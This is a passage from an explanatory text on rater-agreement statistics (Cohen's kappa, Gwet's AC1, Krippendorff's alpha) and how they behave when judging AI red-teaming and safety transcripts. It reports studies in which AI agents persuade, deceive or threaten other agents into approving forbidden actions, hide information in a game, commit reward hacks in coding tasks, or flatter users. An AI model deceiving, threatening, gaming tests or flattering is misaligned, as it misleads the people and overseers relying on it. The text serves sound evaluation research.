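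Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the labels split. Random guesses push labels towards an even split, so he took an uneven split as a sign of little guessing. His estimate is 4 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of "violation" labels. It is 1 if half the labels are "violation" and 0 if all labels are the same. Here it is 4 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.51. Chance agreement is half of that, 0.255, and AC1 is 0.545 ÷ 0.745 = 0.73.

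| Statistic | What a guessing rater does | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Uses each label at their own overall rate | 0.745 | 0.22 |
| Randolph's kappa | Picks every label equally often | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| AC1 | Tosses a fair coin, on some items only | 0.255 | 0.73 |

In the balanced example, chance agreement is 0.50 under all three assumptions, so all three statistics are 0.60. The statistics differ only when one label is rarer than the other.

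### The paradox and the replies to it

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called it a paradox that raters who agree on most items can have a low kappa. (A second paradox in their paper concerns raters who use the labels at different rates and get a higher kappa as a result, as the harsh and the lenient rater did with 0.62 against 0.60.)

Gwet's example is more extreme. Two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both see it in 118 people, only one sees it in the other seven, and they never agree that it is absent. They agree on 94.4% of people, yet Cohen's kappa is −0.02, slightly worse than chance. AC1 is 0.94, which Gwet considers much more consistent with the data.

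*Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter, uses almost the same table to explain why kappa is needed. Two radiologists read 200 films and agree on 95% of them. Each calls five films abnormal, but they never pick the same film. Kappa is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.95. Kappa is presumably the more relevant measure for a patient with an abnormal film, since the radiologists have shown no shared ability to find one. The same is true for the seven people in Gwet's table.

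Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object to how AC1 treats chance. Its term for chance agreement, 2 × π × (1 − π), is also the rate at which two unrelated raters would disagree. As a label becomes rarer, that rate falls and AC1 rises, while kappa falls. AC1 can therefore be high for raters whose labels are unrelated. If two people each flagged 15 of the 100 transcripts without reading any, they would agree on 74.5 on average and their AC1 would be 0.66. The actual raters' AC1 was 0.73, only 0.07 higher. Vach and Gerke also describe two raters who each give the common label to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow. These raters have an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

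Gwet's main evidence for AC1 is a simulation in which 95% of items belonged to one class and raters sometimes guessed. He defined true reliability as the share of items on which both raters knew the answer, after removing the lucky agreements. Averaged over 500 samples for each set-up, kappa fell short of the true value by 32% to 60%, and AC1 by about 2% at most. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising, because Gwet took his definition of the true value from the same framework as AC1. That seems right to me, but the same objection would apply to a simulation in which raters guessed each class as often as they usually chose it, where kappa would do well.

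The disagreement is about what raters do when they are unsure. A rater who knows that violations are rare will probably choose "none" when in doubt, and neither a fair coin nor a random draw at the usual rate describes that habit well.

The choice of statistic can change how agreement is labelled, because many researchers apply Landis and Koch's labels to AC1 as well as kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, did this. For one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.757 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke argue against using the scale for AC1, since Landis and Koch wrote it for kappa and AC1 is nearly always higher. They use the word "whitewashing" for pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 and keep the scale.

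### Which statistic suits red teaming

In red teaming, the rare label is usually the one that matters, because testers want to count and read the successful attacks. Having many correctly labelled refusals helps little with either.

Suppose Gwet's account of guessing is exactly right. We would then expect the table of 5, 10, 10 and 75 if about 5% of the transcripts contain a violation and each rater knows the right answer for 77% of all transcripts and tosses a coin for the other 23%. Each rater flags about four real violations and eleven harmless transcripts. An AC1 of 0.73 is a fair summary of how much these raters know, but about seven in ten of their flags are wrong.

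The people who call kappa paradoxical also have a point, because kappa can change even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. The next table shows kappa for the same two raters judging different models. Each rater labels 90% of violations and 90% of harmless transcripts correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| True violation rate | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Share of flags that are correct |
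|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 8% |

If a developer makes a model safer and its violation rate drops from 50% to 5%, kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.25 even though the raters judge as accurately as before. A manager watching kappa might send them for retraining they don't need. For the same reason, kappa from a test set made up largely of successful attacks doesn't predict the kappa the same raters would reach on ordinary conversations.

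But the last column falls along with kappa, while AC1 rises. Anyone who relies on the flags has good reason to worry at a violation rate of 1%, and only kappa gives that warning. The raters are as good as they ever were, but they are no longer good enough for the job. (Real raters tend to stumble on the same hard transcripts, so their mistakes are not independent and actual agreement would probably be higher.)

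*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, from the University of York, describes an observer who always answers "No" and appears to agree well with a colleague who often says "No". Suppose that rater B stops reading and marks all 100 transcripts "none", while rater A still flags 15. Raw agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.85, Randolph's kappa from 0.60 to 0.70 and AC1 from 0.73 to 0.83, so a laboratory that paid raters according to AC1 would reward B for missing every successful attack. Cohen's kappa, by contrast, drops to exactly 0.

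For red teaming, Cohen's kappa is the better guide to whether the labels can identify successful attacks, but it is a poor way to compare raters across models or test sets with different violation rates.

### Positive and negative agreement

A simple remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend this for medical diagnoses. If *a* is the number of items that both raters flag, *d* the number that neither flags, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them flags, then:

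positive agreement = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d ÷ (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement is the chance that when one rater flags an item, the other does too. In the rare example it is 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33, so a second rater would confirm only one flag in three. Negative agreement in that example is 150 ÷ 170 = 0.88. In the balanced example both are 0.80.

These figures do not correct for chance. Two unrelated raters who each flag 15% of transcripts would have a positive agreement of about 0.15 and a negative agreement of about 0.85. The actual raters reached 0.33 and 0.88. Both scores are 22% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and that percentage is Cohen's kappa. (Both percentages match kappa exactly whenever the two raters flag equally often.) Kappa is low because the raters beat chance by little on either label, and the high negative agreement is mostly due to the large number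 of harmless transcripts.

de Vet and colleagues illustrate the remedy with numbers modelled on a study of arthritis. Two rheumatologists look at pairs of X-rays from 46 patients and judge whether joint damage has progressed. They agree on 38 patients when they know which X-ray came first, and on 38 when they do not, but kappa is 0.45 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. The reason is that doctors who knew the order saw progression in 80% of patients, against 37% for doctors who did not. Positive and negative agreement are 0.89 and 0.56 with the order known, and 0.76 and 0.86 without it. So a doctor who knows the order and finds no progression has only a 56% chance that a colleague will concur, which neither the raw agreement of 83% nor the kappa would reveal.

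De Vet and colleagues explain the difference between kappa and agreement with an analogy. A scale that is off by half a kilogram is fine for weighing adults, whose weights differ by tens of kilograms, but useless for newborns, whose weights differ much less. Kappa likewise measures the raters' disagreement relative to how much the items vary, so the same amount of disagreement gives a lower kappa when nearly all the transcripts are harmless. They conclude that kappa is suited to judging whether a test can tell apart the people in a given population, but that doctors deciding about a single patient need plain agreement. By the same reasoning, red teamers need kappa when they publish a success rate and plain agreement when they decide whether to act on a single flagged transcript.

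Positive agreement also falls as violations become rarer, so it does not solve the problem of comparing raters across models. Its advantage is that readers can see what the fall means.

### How uncertain a kappa is

Rare labels make kappa less precise as well as lower. Raw agreement and the number of transcripts are the same in both examples, so only 1 − p_e changes in the approximate formula for the standard error, falling from 0.50 to 0.255. This roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.08 to 0.16.

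| | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| Rare violations | 0.22 | −0.09 to 0.52 |

When violations are rare, the data are consistent both with agreement no better than chance and with agreement that Landis and Koch would call "moderate". The raters would need about 385 transcripts to get an interval as narrow as the balanced one. The corrected formula, which Gwet reprints, gives a somewhat narrower interval for rare violations, −0.03 to 0.46, but supports the same conclusion.

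Even the better formula is unreliable for small samples. In Gwet's simulation with 20 items and 5% guessing, kappa varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.39, while the formula gave about 0.18. With 100 items, the two nearly matched. Checking agreement on 20 transcripts with one or two violations therefore provides very little information, whatever confidence interval the software reports.

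Positive agreement is uncertain too, because it depends only on the transcripts that at least one rater flagged. The rare example has only 25 of these, and both raters flagged five of them. A 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 9% to 39%, which corresponds to positive agreement of 0.16 to 0.56.

In *Four Bridges*, a published study of AI deception, one of the three human raters chose the same category as the automatic classifier in 83% of 24 runs, with a kappa of 0.78. When the researchers merged the categories into broader families, that rater's raw agreement rose to 88% but kappa fell to 0.72, because chance matches are more common with fewer categories. The approximate formula gives an interval from about 0.42 to the maximum of 1 for the kappa of 0.72, so the drop could easily be noise.

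Gwet warns in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula widely used for Fleiss' kappa, a measure for studies with more than two raters, is invalid for confidence intervals. The SPSS statistics package uses this formula. Fleiss derived it on the assumption that raters agree only by chance. It can help test whether raters agree more than chance would predict, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how precise a kappa of 0.6 is. One alternative is the jackknife, which recalculates kappa with each item left out in turn and estimates the variance from the spread of the results.

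All of these intervals apply to the same raters rating a new sample of items. Gwet's formulas deliberately leave out the uncertainty from choosing different raters. If a laboratory checks agreement with two people and then hires twenty others to do the labelling, the interval understates the uncertainty.

### What to report with a kappa

A kappa of 0.22 could come from the raters above, who agree on 80 transcripts in 100, or from raters who each flag half of the transcripts and agree on 61. Readers can tell these apart only if the report gives them:

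- The statistic, by its full name, with the weights if it has any. The same labels gave 0.22 under Cohen's kappa and 0.60 under Randolph's.
- How often each rater used each label. For two raters the best option is the whole table of counts, from which a reader can work out every statistic in this section, including positive and negative agreement.
- The number of items and raters, and how the researchers chose the items. A sample with extra violations added will usually have a higher kappa than ordinary traffic.
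- A confidence interval and the method behind it.

For two raters and two labels, Cohen's kappa, the number of items, and the number each rater flagged are enough to recover a missing agreement table. Suppose kappa is 0.22 on 100 transcripts and each rater flagged 15. Chance agreement is then 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and raw agreement is 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.745 = 0.80. The raters therefore disagreed on 20 transcripts, ten in each direction, and both flagged only five.

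## How far raters agree on harm, deception and cheating by AI systems

Published scores for human agreement about the behaviour of AI systems range from below zero to about 0.8. Most are below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The scores come from different statistics and very different tasks, so raters with low agreement were not always careless, and high agreement can result largely from which items were chosen.

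### Whether an attack worked

Ganguli and colleagues published an early red-teaming study in 2022, in which 324 crowd workers judged about 35% of their own 38,961 attacks successful. To check whether others agreed, the team compared these scores with those of three other raters for each of 1,000 sampled transcripts, 500 from each of two large models.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 across the four people who scored each attack, including the attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the team converted the scores to yes/no verdicts, counting 3 and 4 as success. Agreement was higher on both scales without the attacker, reaching 0.55 for the other three raters' yes/no verdicts. The team called this "poor to fair" agreement, though 0.49 and 0.55 fall under "moderate" in Landis and Koch's table.

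Splitting the scale in two counts every pair of adjacent scores as agreement except 2 and 3. This probably explains much of the rise from 0.32 to 0.49. A weighted statistic on the original scores would probably also have been above 0.32.

Even with a kappa of 0.55, two raters would disagree about whether the attack had worked in about 20% of transcripts. This assumes that about 35% of the sampled attacks succeeded, as the attackers' own scores suggest for the whole collection.

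The attackers may have lowered agreement because they knew what they had been trying to get out of the model, while the raters had only the transcript. The raters' agreement with each other may also be slightly inflated, because they shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and swap examples. The team had set up the channel mainly to support people who spent their days reading unpleasant conversations.

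### How harmful an answer is

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, report much higher agreement. They had 26 red teamers write 726 prompts that asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only counterpart that used the same strategy. Four models answered every prompt, producing 2,904 answers.

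Another 17 trained raters scored the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (severe and possibly irreversible harm). They did not know which model had written an answer or whether the prompt had included an image. They gave 47,408 scores, about 16 per answer, and Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.80.

The mix of models probably raised alpha, because pooling a very unsafe model with a fairly safe one widens the spread of scores. Raters judged about 62% of Pixtral 12B's answers to be harmful, against about 11% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Agreement on the Claude answers alone was notably lower.

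Van Doren and Ford attribute this to Claude's frequent refusals, not to real disagreement about harm. Their explanation is plausible, since alpha tends to be low when nearly every answer gets the same score. But it means the 0.80 is little evidence of how well these raters would agree on a model that mostly refuses, which is how developers hope their models will behave.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) invented 90 messages from people with mental-health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which. The rubric described every point on every scale, and the psychiatrists had first spent 90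 minutes practising on other examples and discussing their differences.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
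| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

By the pooled intraclass correlation, only about 27% of the variance in scores came from differences between the things scored. That figure is a little high, since the eight separate values average 0.21. The pooled calculation probably also counts differences between factors, some of which get higher scores than others, as agreement between raters. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the pooled value to 0.525, and by the same formula it would take eleven such psychiatrists to reach 0.80.

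The boundaries factor covered how clearly a model stated its limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the model to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The strict one gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the lenient one scored 4.

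Alpha can be negative when some raters are consistently harsher than others, so the value of −0.203 need not mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. Suppose that three raters ignored the answers and always gave 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Any two of them would disagree about every answer, but two scores drawn at random from all the scores would match a third of the time, because both might come from the same rater. Disagreement would be 1.5 times the level expected by chance, and alpha would be −0.5. The intraclass correlation for the factor is slightly positive because its formula estimates the raters' severity separately from the differences between answers. The psychiatrists agreed a little about which answers were better, but they used different parts of the scale.

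On most other factors the disagreements were smaller than the coefficients suggest. Jafari and colleagues found that the three scores for an answer lay an average of 0.46 to 0.60 points from their mean, depending on the kind of risk. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 would give 0.44, and 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67, so typically one psychiatrist was a point away from the other two, or the disagreement was slightly larger. The coefficients are so low probably partly because four capable models wrote answers of similar quality, which left little variation for the psychiatrists to agree about.

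According to the study's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, however, it was highest for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602), marginally above suicidal ideation (0.598) and followed by self-harm (0.566). It was lowest for answers about ADHD (0.461). The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256, so the data support a difference between high-risk and low-risk topics but leave its size uncertain.

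The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the two harm scales. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats a high harm score as a sign of more harm. If 5 meant safe, the strictest psychiatrist would have seen the least danger, not the most as the paper claims.

Psychiatrists also disagree when diagnosing patients. Jafari and colleagues cite the field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, where kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. They argue that the disagreement in their own study reflects principled differences rather than error, which is a separate question from how much raters disagree.

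### What an agent did

*Inter-Agent Influence* suggests that judgements about agents are no easier, although it might seem clear whether an agent threatened someone. In most of its transcripts, one AI agent uses persuasion, deception or threats to try to get another to approve something that the rules forbid, such as releasing code with a security flaw. The 247 raters came from the crowd-work platform Prolific and judged 300 transcripts. 53 of these were each rated by two people, which allowed the researchers to measure agreement between humans.

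The first part of the task had four yes/no questions about the agent that wanted approval.

| Question | Answers from both raters | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it argue beyond neutral presentation? | 53 | 58% | 0.17 |
| Did it express a threat? | 53 | 77% | 0.39 |
| Did it refuse one of its own instructions? | 53 | 66% | 0.08 |
| Did it change the proposal? | 39 | 72% | 0.09 |
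| All four | 198 | 68% | 0.27 |

Raters agreed most about threats, but the samples are too small to rank the questions with confidence. The approximate formula for the standard error gives an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for agreement about threats and −0.3 to 0.4 for refusals.

In the second part, raters judged whether an automatic scorer had been right to flag statements as, for example, false claims or threats. Two raters gave the same verdict on 76% of the statements, but kappa was only 0.14. Raters accepted most of the flags, and the published figures imply that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. For false claims, kappa was 0.01, even though raters could open the reference documents the scorer had used.

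The raters had a hard task and little practice. Each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes, and the 247 raters gave only 353 ratings, so most read one or two transcripts. The conversations covered privacy law, code review and research methods, and raters were told that they did not need to follow the technical details. The researchers reread 48 cases in which raters had rejected the scorer's answer, and attributed 12 to scorer errors and almost all of the other 36 to an ambiguous rubric. For three of the persuasion techniques, for example, the rubric's definitions were narrower than its examples, and raters tended to follow the definitions while the scorer followed the examples.

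*Four Bridges* used three raters and a tighter rubric. The raters classified 24 of the 392 runs, three for each of the eight models that played the agent that knew where the death room was. The eight possible categories were four kinds of deception, three kinds of honest behaviour, and a mixed one. Raters first judged how clearly the agent's messages had identified the room, on a four-step scale from no signal to naming it outright. They then recorded whether the agent had done any of four specific things, such as proposing the room to somebody else. A fixed rule turned these two answers into a category, so raters did not have to decide directly whether the agent was deceptive.

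Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for the eight categories and 0.76 for the three broader families (honest, mixed and deceptive). The researchers call this level of agreement tentative by the usual thresholds and note that the interval around it is wide. With so few runs, a single one can shift the result. If two ratings drawn at random would differ about three-quarters of the time, each run on which one rater disagreed with the others lowers alpha by about 0.04, and three fewer such runs would have raised it above 0.80.

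The highest agreement about agents comes from TRACE, the set of coding transcripts in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. The three software engineers who reviewed it each had a relevant degree and at least two years in industry. Kappa was 0.776 for whether a transcript contained a reward hack and 0.820 for which type it was. (The paper also quotes the 0.82 by itself when it describes the review, so readers could easily mistake it for agreement on whether there was a hack.)

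A language model wrote the transcripts that the engineers rated, each from a prompt that named a particular hack or asked for honest work on a similar task. The engineers rejected about a fifth of them, more often for subjective types of hack such as needless complexity, and the researchers kept 517. The researchers also removed items with high disagreement, according to the paper's description of the realism scores.

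### Why the figures differ so much

The studies differ in nearly everything that can move an agreement statistic:

| Study | What raters judged | Raters per item | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack, yes/no | 3 | 1,000 | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 |
| Van Doren and Ford | Harm, 1 to 5 | about 16 | 2,904 | Alpha about 0.80 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities, 1 to 5 | 3 | 360 | ICC 0.269, alpha 0.147 |
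| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Four yes/no questions | 2 | 53 | Kappa 0.27 |
| *Four Bridges* | One of eight categories | 3 | 24 | Alpha 0.71 |
| TRACE | Reward hack, yes/no | 3 | 517 kept | Kappa 0.776 |

The scale is the only condition whose effect can be seen on identical labels. Merging scores or categories raised kappa from 0.32 to 0.49 for the attacks and alpha from 0.71 to 0.76 for the game. Agreement on a fine scale is not always low, since the raters with an alpha of 0.80 used five points. The result also depends on the statistic, as the psychiatrists' scores gave 0.269 on one and 0.147 on another.

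TRACE's kappa of 0.776 is helped by a nearly even split in its transcripts, 268 with a hack and 249 without. Engineers who were each right 94% of the time and made independent mistakes would be expected to reach about that kappa on such a set. If the same engineers read ordinary coding transcripts, 5% of which contained a hack, they would still agree on 89% of them, but kappa would be about 0.40. Quoting 0.776 as the reliability of a search for rare cheating would therefore badly overstate it.

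Removing difficult items raises agreement even if the raters' judgment is no better. In the balanced example with 100 transcripts, two raters disagreed on 20 and kappa was 0.60. If the researchers had removed ten of the disputed transcripts, the raters would have agreed on 80 of the remaining 90, and kappa would have been 0.78. This may be reasonable in a benchmark, which needs items with a clear answer, but people who read real transcripts cannot skip the doubtful ones.

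Agreement also depends on which model is being rated. Disagreement among the psychiatrists about boundaries was highest for GPT-5's answers, and disagreement about empathy was highest for Grok-4's. Jafari and colleagues conclude that a reliability figure from one model's answers may not hold for another's, and the lower agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the image study is consistent with this. Laboratories would therefore have to measure agreement again for each new model.

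Professional qualifications don't explain the differences in agreement well, because psychiatrists agreed poorly, as did crowd workers judging agents, while engineers agreed well. A likelier explanation is the kind of question. An engineer can often settle whether an agent rewrote a test by pointing to a line of code, but nothing in a transcript settles how much warmth a distressed person needs. Consistent with this, the engineers rejected the more subjective types of hack more often. False claims fit less well, since raters could check them against documents and kappa was still 0.01, but that figure comes from a task in which raters approved or rejected a verdict they had already seen.

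Practice may also affect agreement. The 17 raters in the image study each scored nearly 2,800 answers, while the crowd workers who read about agents each scored one or two transcripts. Long practice gives raters time to settle into the same habits, but also to get tired, and an agreement figure for the whole project would not show that fatigue.

A detailed rubric helps if it turns the judgement into questions of fact, as the one for the game did. The psychiatrists' rubric described every score on the boundaries scale, but they still interpreted its words by different standards, and 90 minutes of discussion had either not revealed this difference or not changed it.

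Longer transcripts probably make agreement harder, because two people who read 40 minutes of conversation may notice different things, but the evidence for this is weak. The engineers agreed well on the TRACE transcripts, which averaged 26 turns, while most of the red-team conversations had four turns or fewer and produced a kappa of 0.55 at best. Length may matter mainly when the decisive passage is hard to find. On average, the engineers rated the hacks in TRACE as between easy and medium to detect, which meant between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour. The six projects were very different, and none varied length, or any condition other than the scale, while holding the rest fixed, so the explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

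### When one person checks an automatic grader

Many projects report "inter-rater reliability" when they have only compared one person with a language model. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and flattery in spoken conversations with AI, is one example. A language model coded the transcripts, and the primary researcher coded a test set. For sycophancy, meaning that the AI told the user what the user wanted to hear, the two agreed 94.7% of the time with a kappa of 0.64. The study calls this agreement substantial and therefore judged the model reliable enough to code the remaining transcripts.

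The test set had 19 transcripts, so 94.7% means the researcher and the model agreed on 18. Kappa could then be 0.64 only if they agreed on the less common label once and on the common label 17 times. The description "substantial" therefore depends on a single transcript. If they had disagreed on that one too, kappa would have been about zero or below. Another code in the same study also had 94.7% agreement, but its kappa was 0 because either the researcher or the model gave every transcript the same label.

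A larger sample would make the comparison between the researcher's labels and the model's more precise, but it would not measure agreement between people. If the researcher has an unusual idea of flattery and the model's instructions express the same idea, the two will agree closely, while a second person might object to half of their labels. *The AI's Poker Face* therefore also had a second person code the test transcripts, to measure agreement between people.

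Human raters can agree with an automatic scorer more often than they agree with each other. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, they matched the scorer on 75% of the yes/no questions (kappa 0.45) but matched each other on only 68% (kappa 0.27). Reporting only their agreement with the scorer would have made the raters look more consistent than they were.

The scorer may have been more accurate than the human raters. If every question has a right answer and everyone's mistakes are independent, two raters who agree 68% of the time are each right about 80% of the time. A scorer that agrees with such raters 75% of the time is then right about 92% of the time. Under these assumptions, the scorer should agree with two raters who agree with each other in about 87% of cases, and it did so in 84%. But the assumptions are doubtful, because raters working independently departed from the rubric in some of the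 same ways.

When a study uses only one rater, the choice of rater can decide the result. The three raters in *Four Bridges* used the same rubric on the same 24 runs, but their kappas with the automatic classifier on the eight categories were 0.67, 0.78 and 0.95. The classifier would have looked nearly perfect if the study had used only the rater at 0.95, although it chose a different category from the rater at 0.67 in a quarter of the runs.

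## When disagreement is error and when it is a difference of judgement

Researchers who find a kappa of 0.3 among their raters usually conclude that the labels are bad. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Every item has one right label.
2. Raters who give an item different labels therefore cannot all be right.
3. Low agreement therefore means many wrong labels, and researchers should retrain the raters or discard the disputed labels.

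Anyone who infers a minimum error rate from disagreement relies on the first two steps. Whether those steps hold depends on what the raters are judging.

### The argument applied to three labels

Suppose raters must say whether an agent deleted a file. The logs contain the command and its result, so if two raters disagree, one of them has missed something. Steps 1 and 2 hold here, provided the rubric covers odd cases, such as an agent that overwrites the file with an empty one or starts a script that deletes it an hour later. Step 3 holds only in part. Training can teach raters to look for scripts, but discarding the disputed transcripts would mostly remove the well-hidden deletions, which testers most want to find.

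Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a simple door lock without a key, and the chatbot explains how. A rater who pictures somebody locked out of their own house calls the answer harmless, while one who pictures a burglar calls it harmful. Both have read the answer correctly. If a rubric told them to judge by either the most likely user or the worst plausible one, there would be one right label. Without such a rule, the raters are answering different questions. Training can't help until somebody chooses between the two rules, and that choice is a matter of policy.

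A third chatbot writes a persuasive speech for legalising assisted dying, and raters must say whether writing it was morally acceptable. Some philosophers think that moral questions have one right answer, so step 1 may be true even here. But neither rater can point to a line in the transcript that settles the question, and no laboratory has an agreed method for settling it, so the disagreement can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. Training raters would mean asking them to apply the laboratory's view instead of their own. That may be reasonable, but the labels would then record the laboratory's view.

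Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort labelling tasks similarly. They treat disagreement as noise in tasks about surface features, such as how often a name occurs. In other tasks, researchers can define the labels well but should still expect some reasonable disagreement, as with an ambiguous photograph. In the most subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist language, raters have to draw on their own beliefs. Kraus and Kroll want researchers to keep and analyse disagreement in the last two kinds of task, though they warn that some of it will still be noise.

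They also warn against forcing agreement with ever more detailed rules. They cite a study of television violence by researchers in Los Angeles, who concentrated on getting their raters to agree and succeeded. The study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

### Four sources of disagreement

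Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, the rubric is vague, a rater lacks the knowledge the item requires, or they hold different settled views.

Slips include misreading, skipping a passage and clicking the wrong box. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater who twice scored the same chatbot reply, which merely repeated the user's words. The scores were 47 and 1 out of 100, and the 47 probably means that the rater had not read the reply carefully. Slips can make up a good part of what looks like disagreement. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters went back over their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that they accepted as simultaneously true, the figure was at least 72% for every question. (Raters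 who look at a colleague's answer may concede its merits partly out of politeness, so this could be too generous.)

A vague rubric leaves raters to fill the gaps. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". A rater could label "Berlin" as a place or, since the word stands for a government, as an organisation, and only the instructions can settle which label is correct. Raters also judge more than they are asked to. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images for harm and analysed the 5,372 comments they left. Although the instructions gave priority to the image, many raters also judged the text prompt behind it. The instructions did not mention image quality, and some raters treated a distorted face as a sign of pain while others saw a harmless glitch.

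Missing expertise is a problem when the right label depends on specialised knowledge, such as whether a recipe would produce a working drug. More knowledgeable raters can fix this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses the term impossibility for a similar-looking problem that expertise doesn't solve, where the item itself lacks the information needed to label it. For instance, whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and a transcript may not show that. The remedy is to give raters more context or drop the item.

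Disagreement is hardest to remove when raters have settled on different approaches. Three psychiatrists scored chatbot answers for Jafari and colleagues, and in interviews afterwards they explained how they had judged them. One first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient if it could not. Another considered whether it would lead a distressed person to seek help, and marked down an answer "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third stressed cultural context, and wanted chatbots to state their limits explicitly because they cannot know how isolated a user is or whom the user might consult. Jafari and colleagues consider all three approaches legitimate clinical philosophies.

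How much each source of disagreement contributes varies with the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that a 2023 study of offensive language separated sloppy labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main source. That finding is weak evidence about why raters disagree when they judge agents that delete files.

### What tells the sources apart

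An agreement statistic cannot separate these sources, because all four lower it. Researchers need other evidence:

| Source | When the rater labels the item again | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes the label | The rater withdraws it on rereading |
| Vague rubric | Often repeats it | Raters explain the rule differently, and a clearer rule brings them together |
| Missing expertise | May repeat it or waver | Qualified raters agree with each other, or an outside check gives the answer |
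| Settled difference | Repeats it | Raters follow each other's reasoning and still differ, in the same direction on many items |

Asking raters for their reasons is a simple way to find slips. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. In a second round they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. The study counts a label as an error only if every rater who chose it rejects their own explanation. Otherwise the label counts as legitimate variation, however few people chose it. This rule treats minority views more fairly than a majority vote does, but it also accepts labels from raters who are confidently mistaken, so it works less well for questions that require expertise.

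Patterns across groups of raters are another clue, since accidental errors should not depend on who the rater is. Wang and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Men rated the harm to others 0.36 points higher than the harm to themselves, and women rated it 0.22 points higher. This difference between men and women hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so it was not just a reaction to pictures of women. The difference is small, though, so knowing a rater's gender would explain little about any single disagreement.

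Raters may disagree because the rubric is vague or because they hold different standards, and the two causes are easy to confuse. Both probably affected the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries. The strictest and the most lenient psychiatrist would probably have scored much closer together if the rubric had said whether an answer must remind users that they are talking to an AI. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless call the question one of irreducible conflict, and in a sense they are right, because whoever wrote the rubric would have had to choose one psychiatrist's standard, and the other would still have thought it wrong.

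*Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends the same remedies for subjectivity as for ambiguity, namely better instructions and a refined set of labels. Kraus and Kroll would instead keep the range of answers. Better instructions suit a laboratory that wants to enforce its own policy, while the range of answers is more useful to one that wants to know how the public would react.

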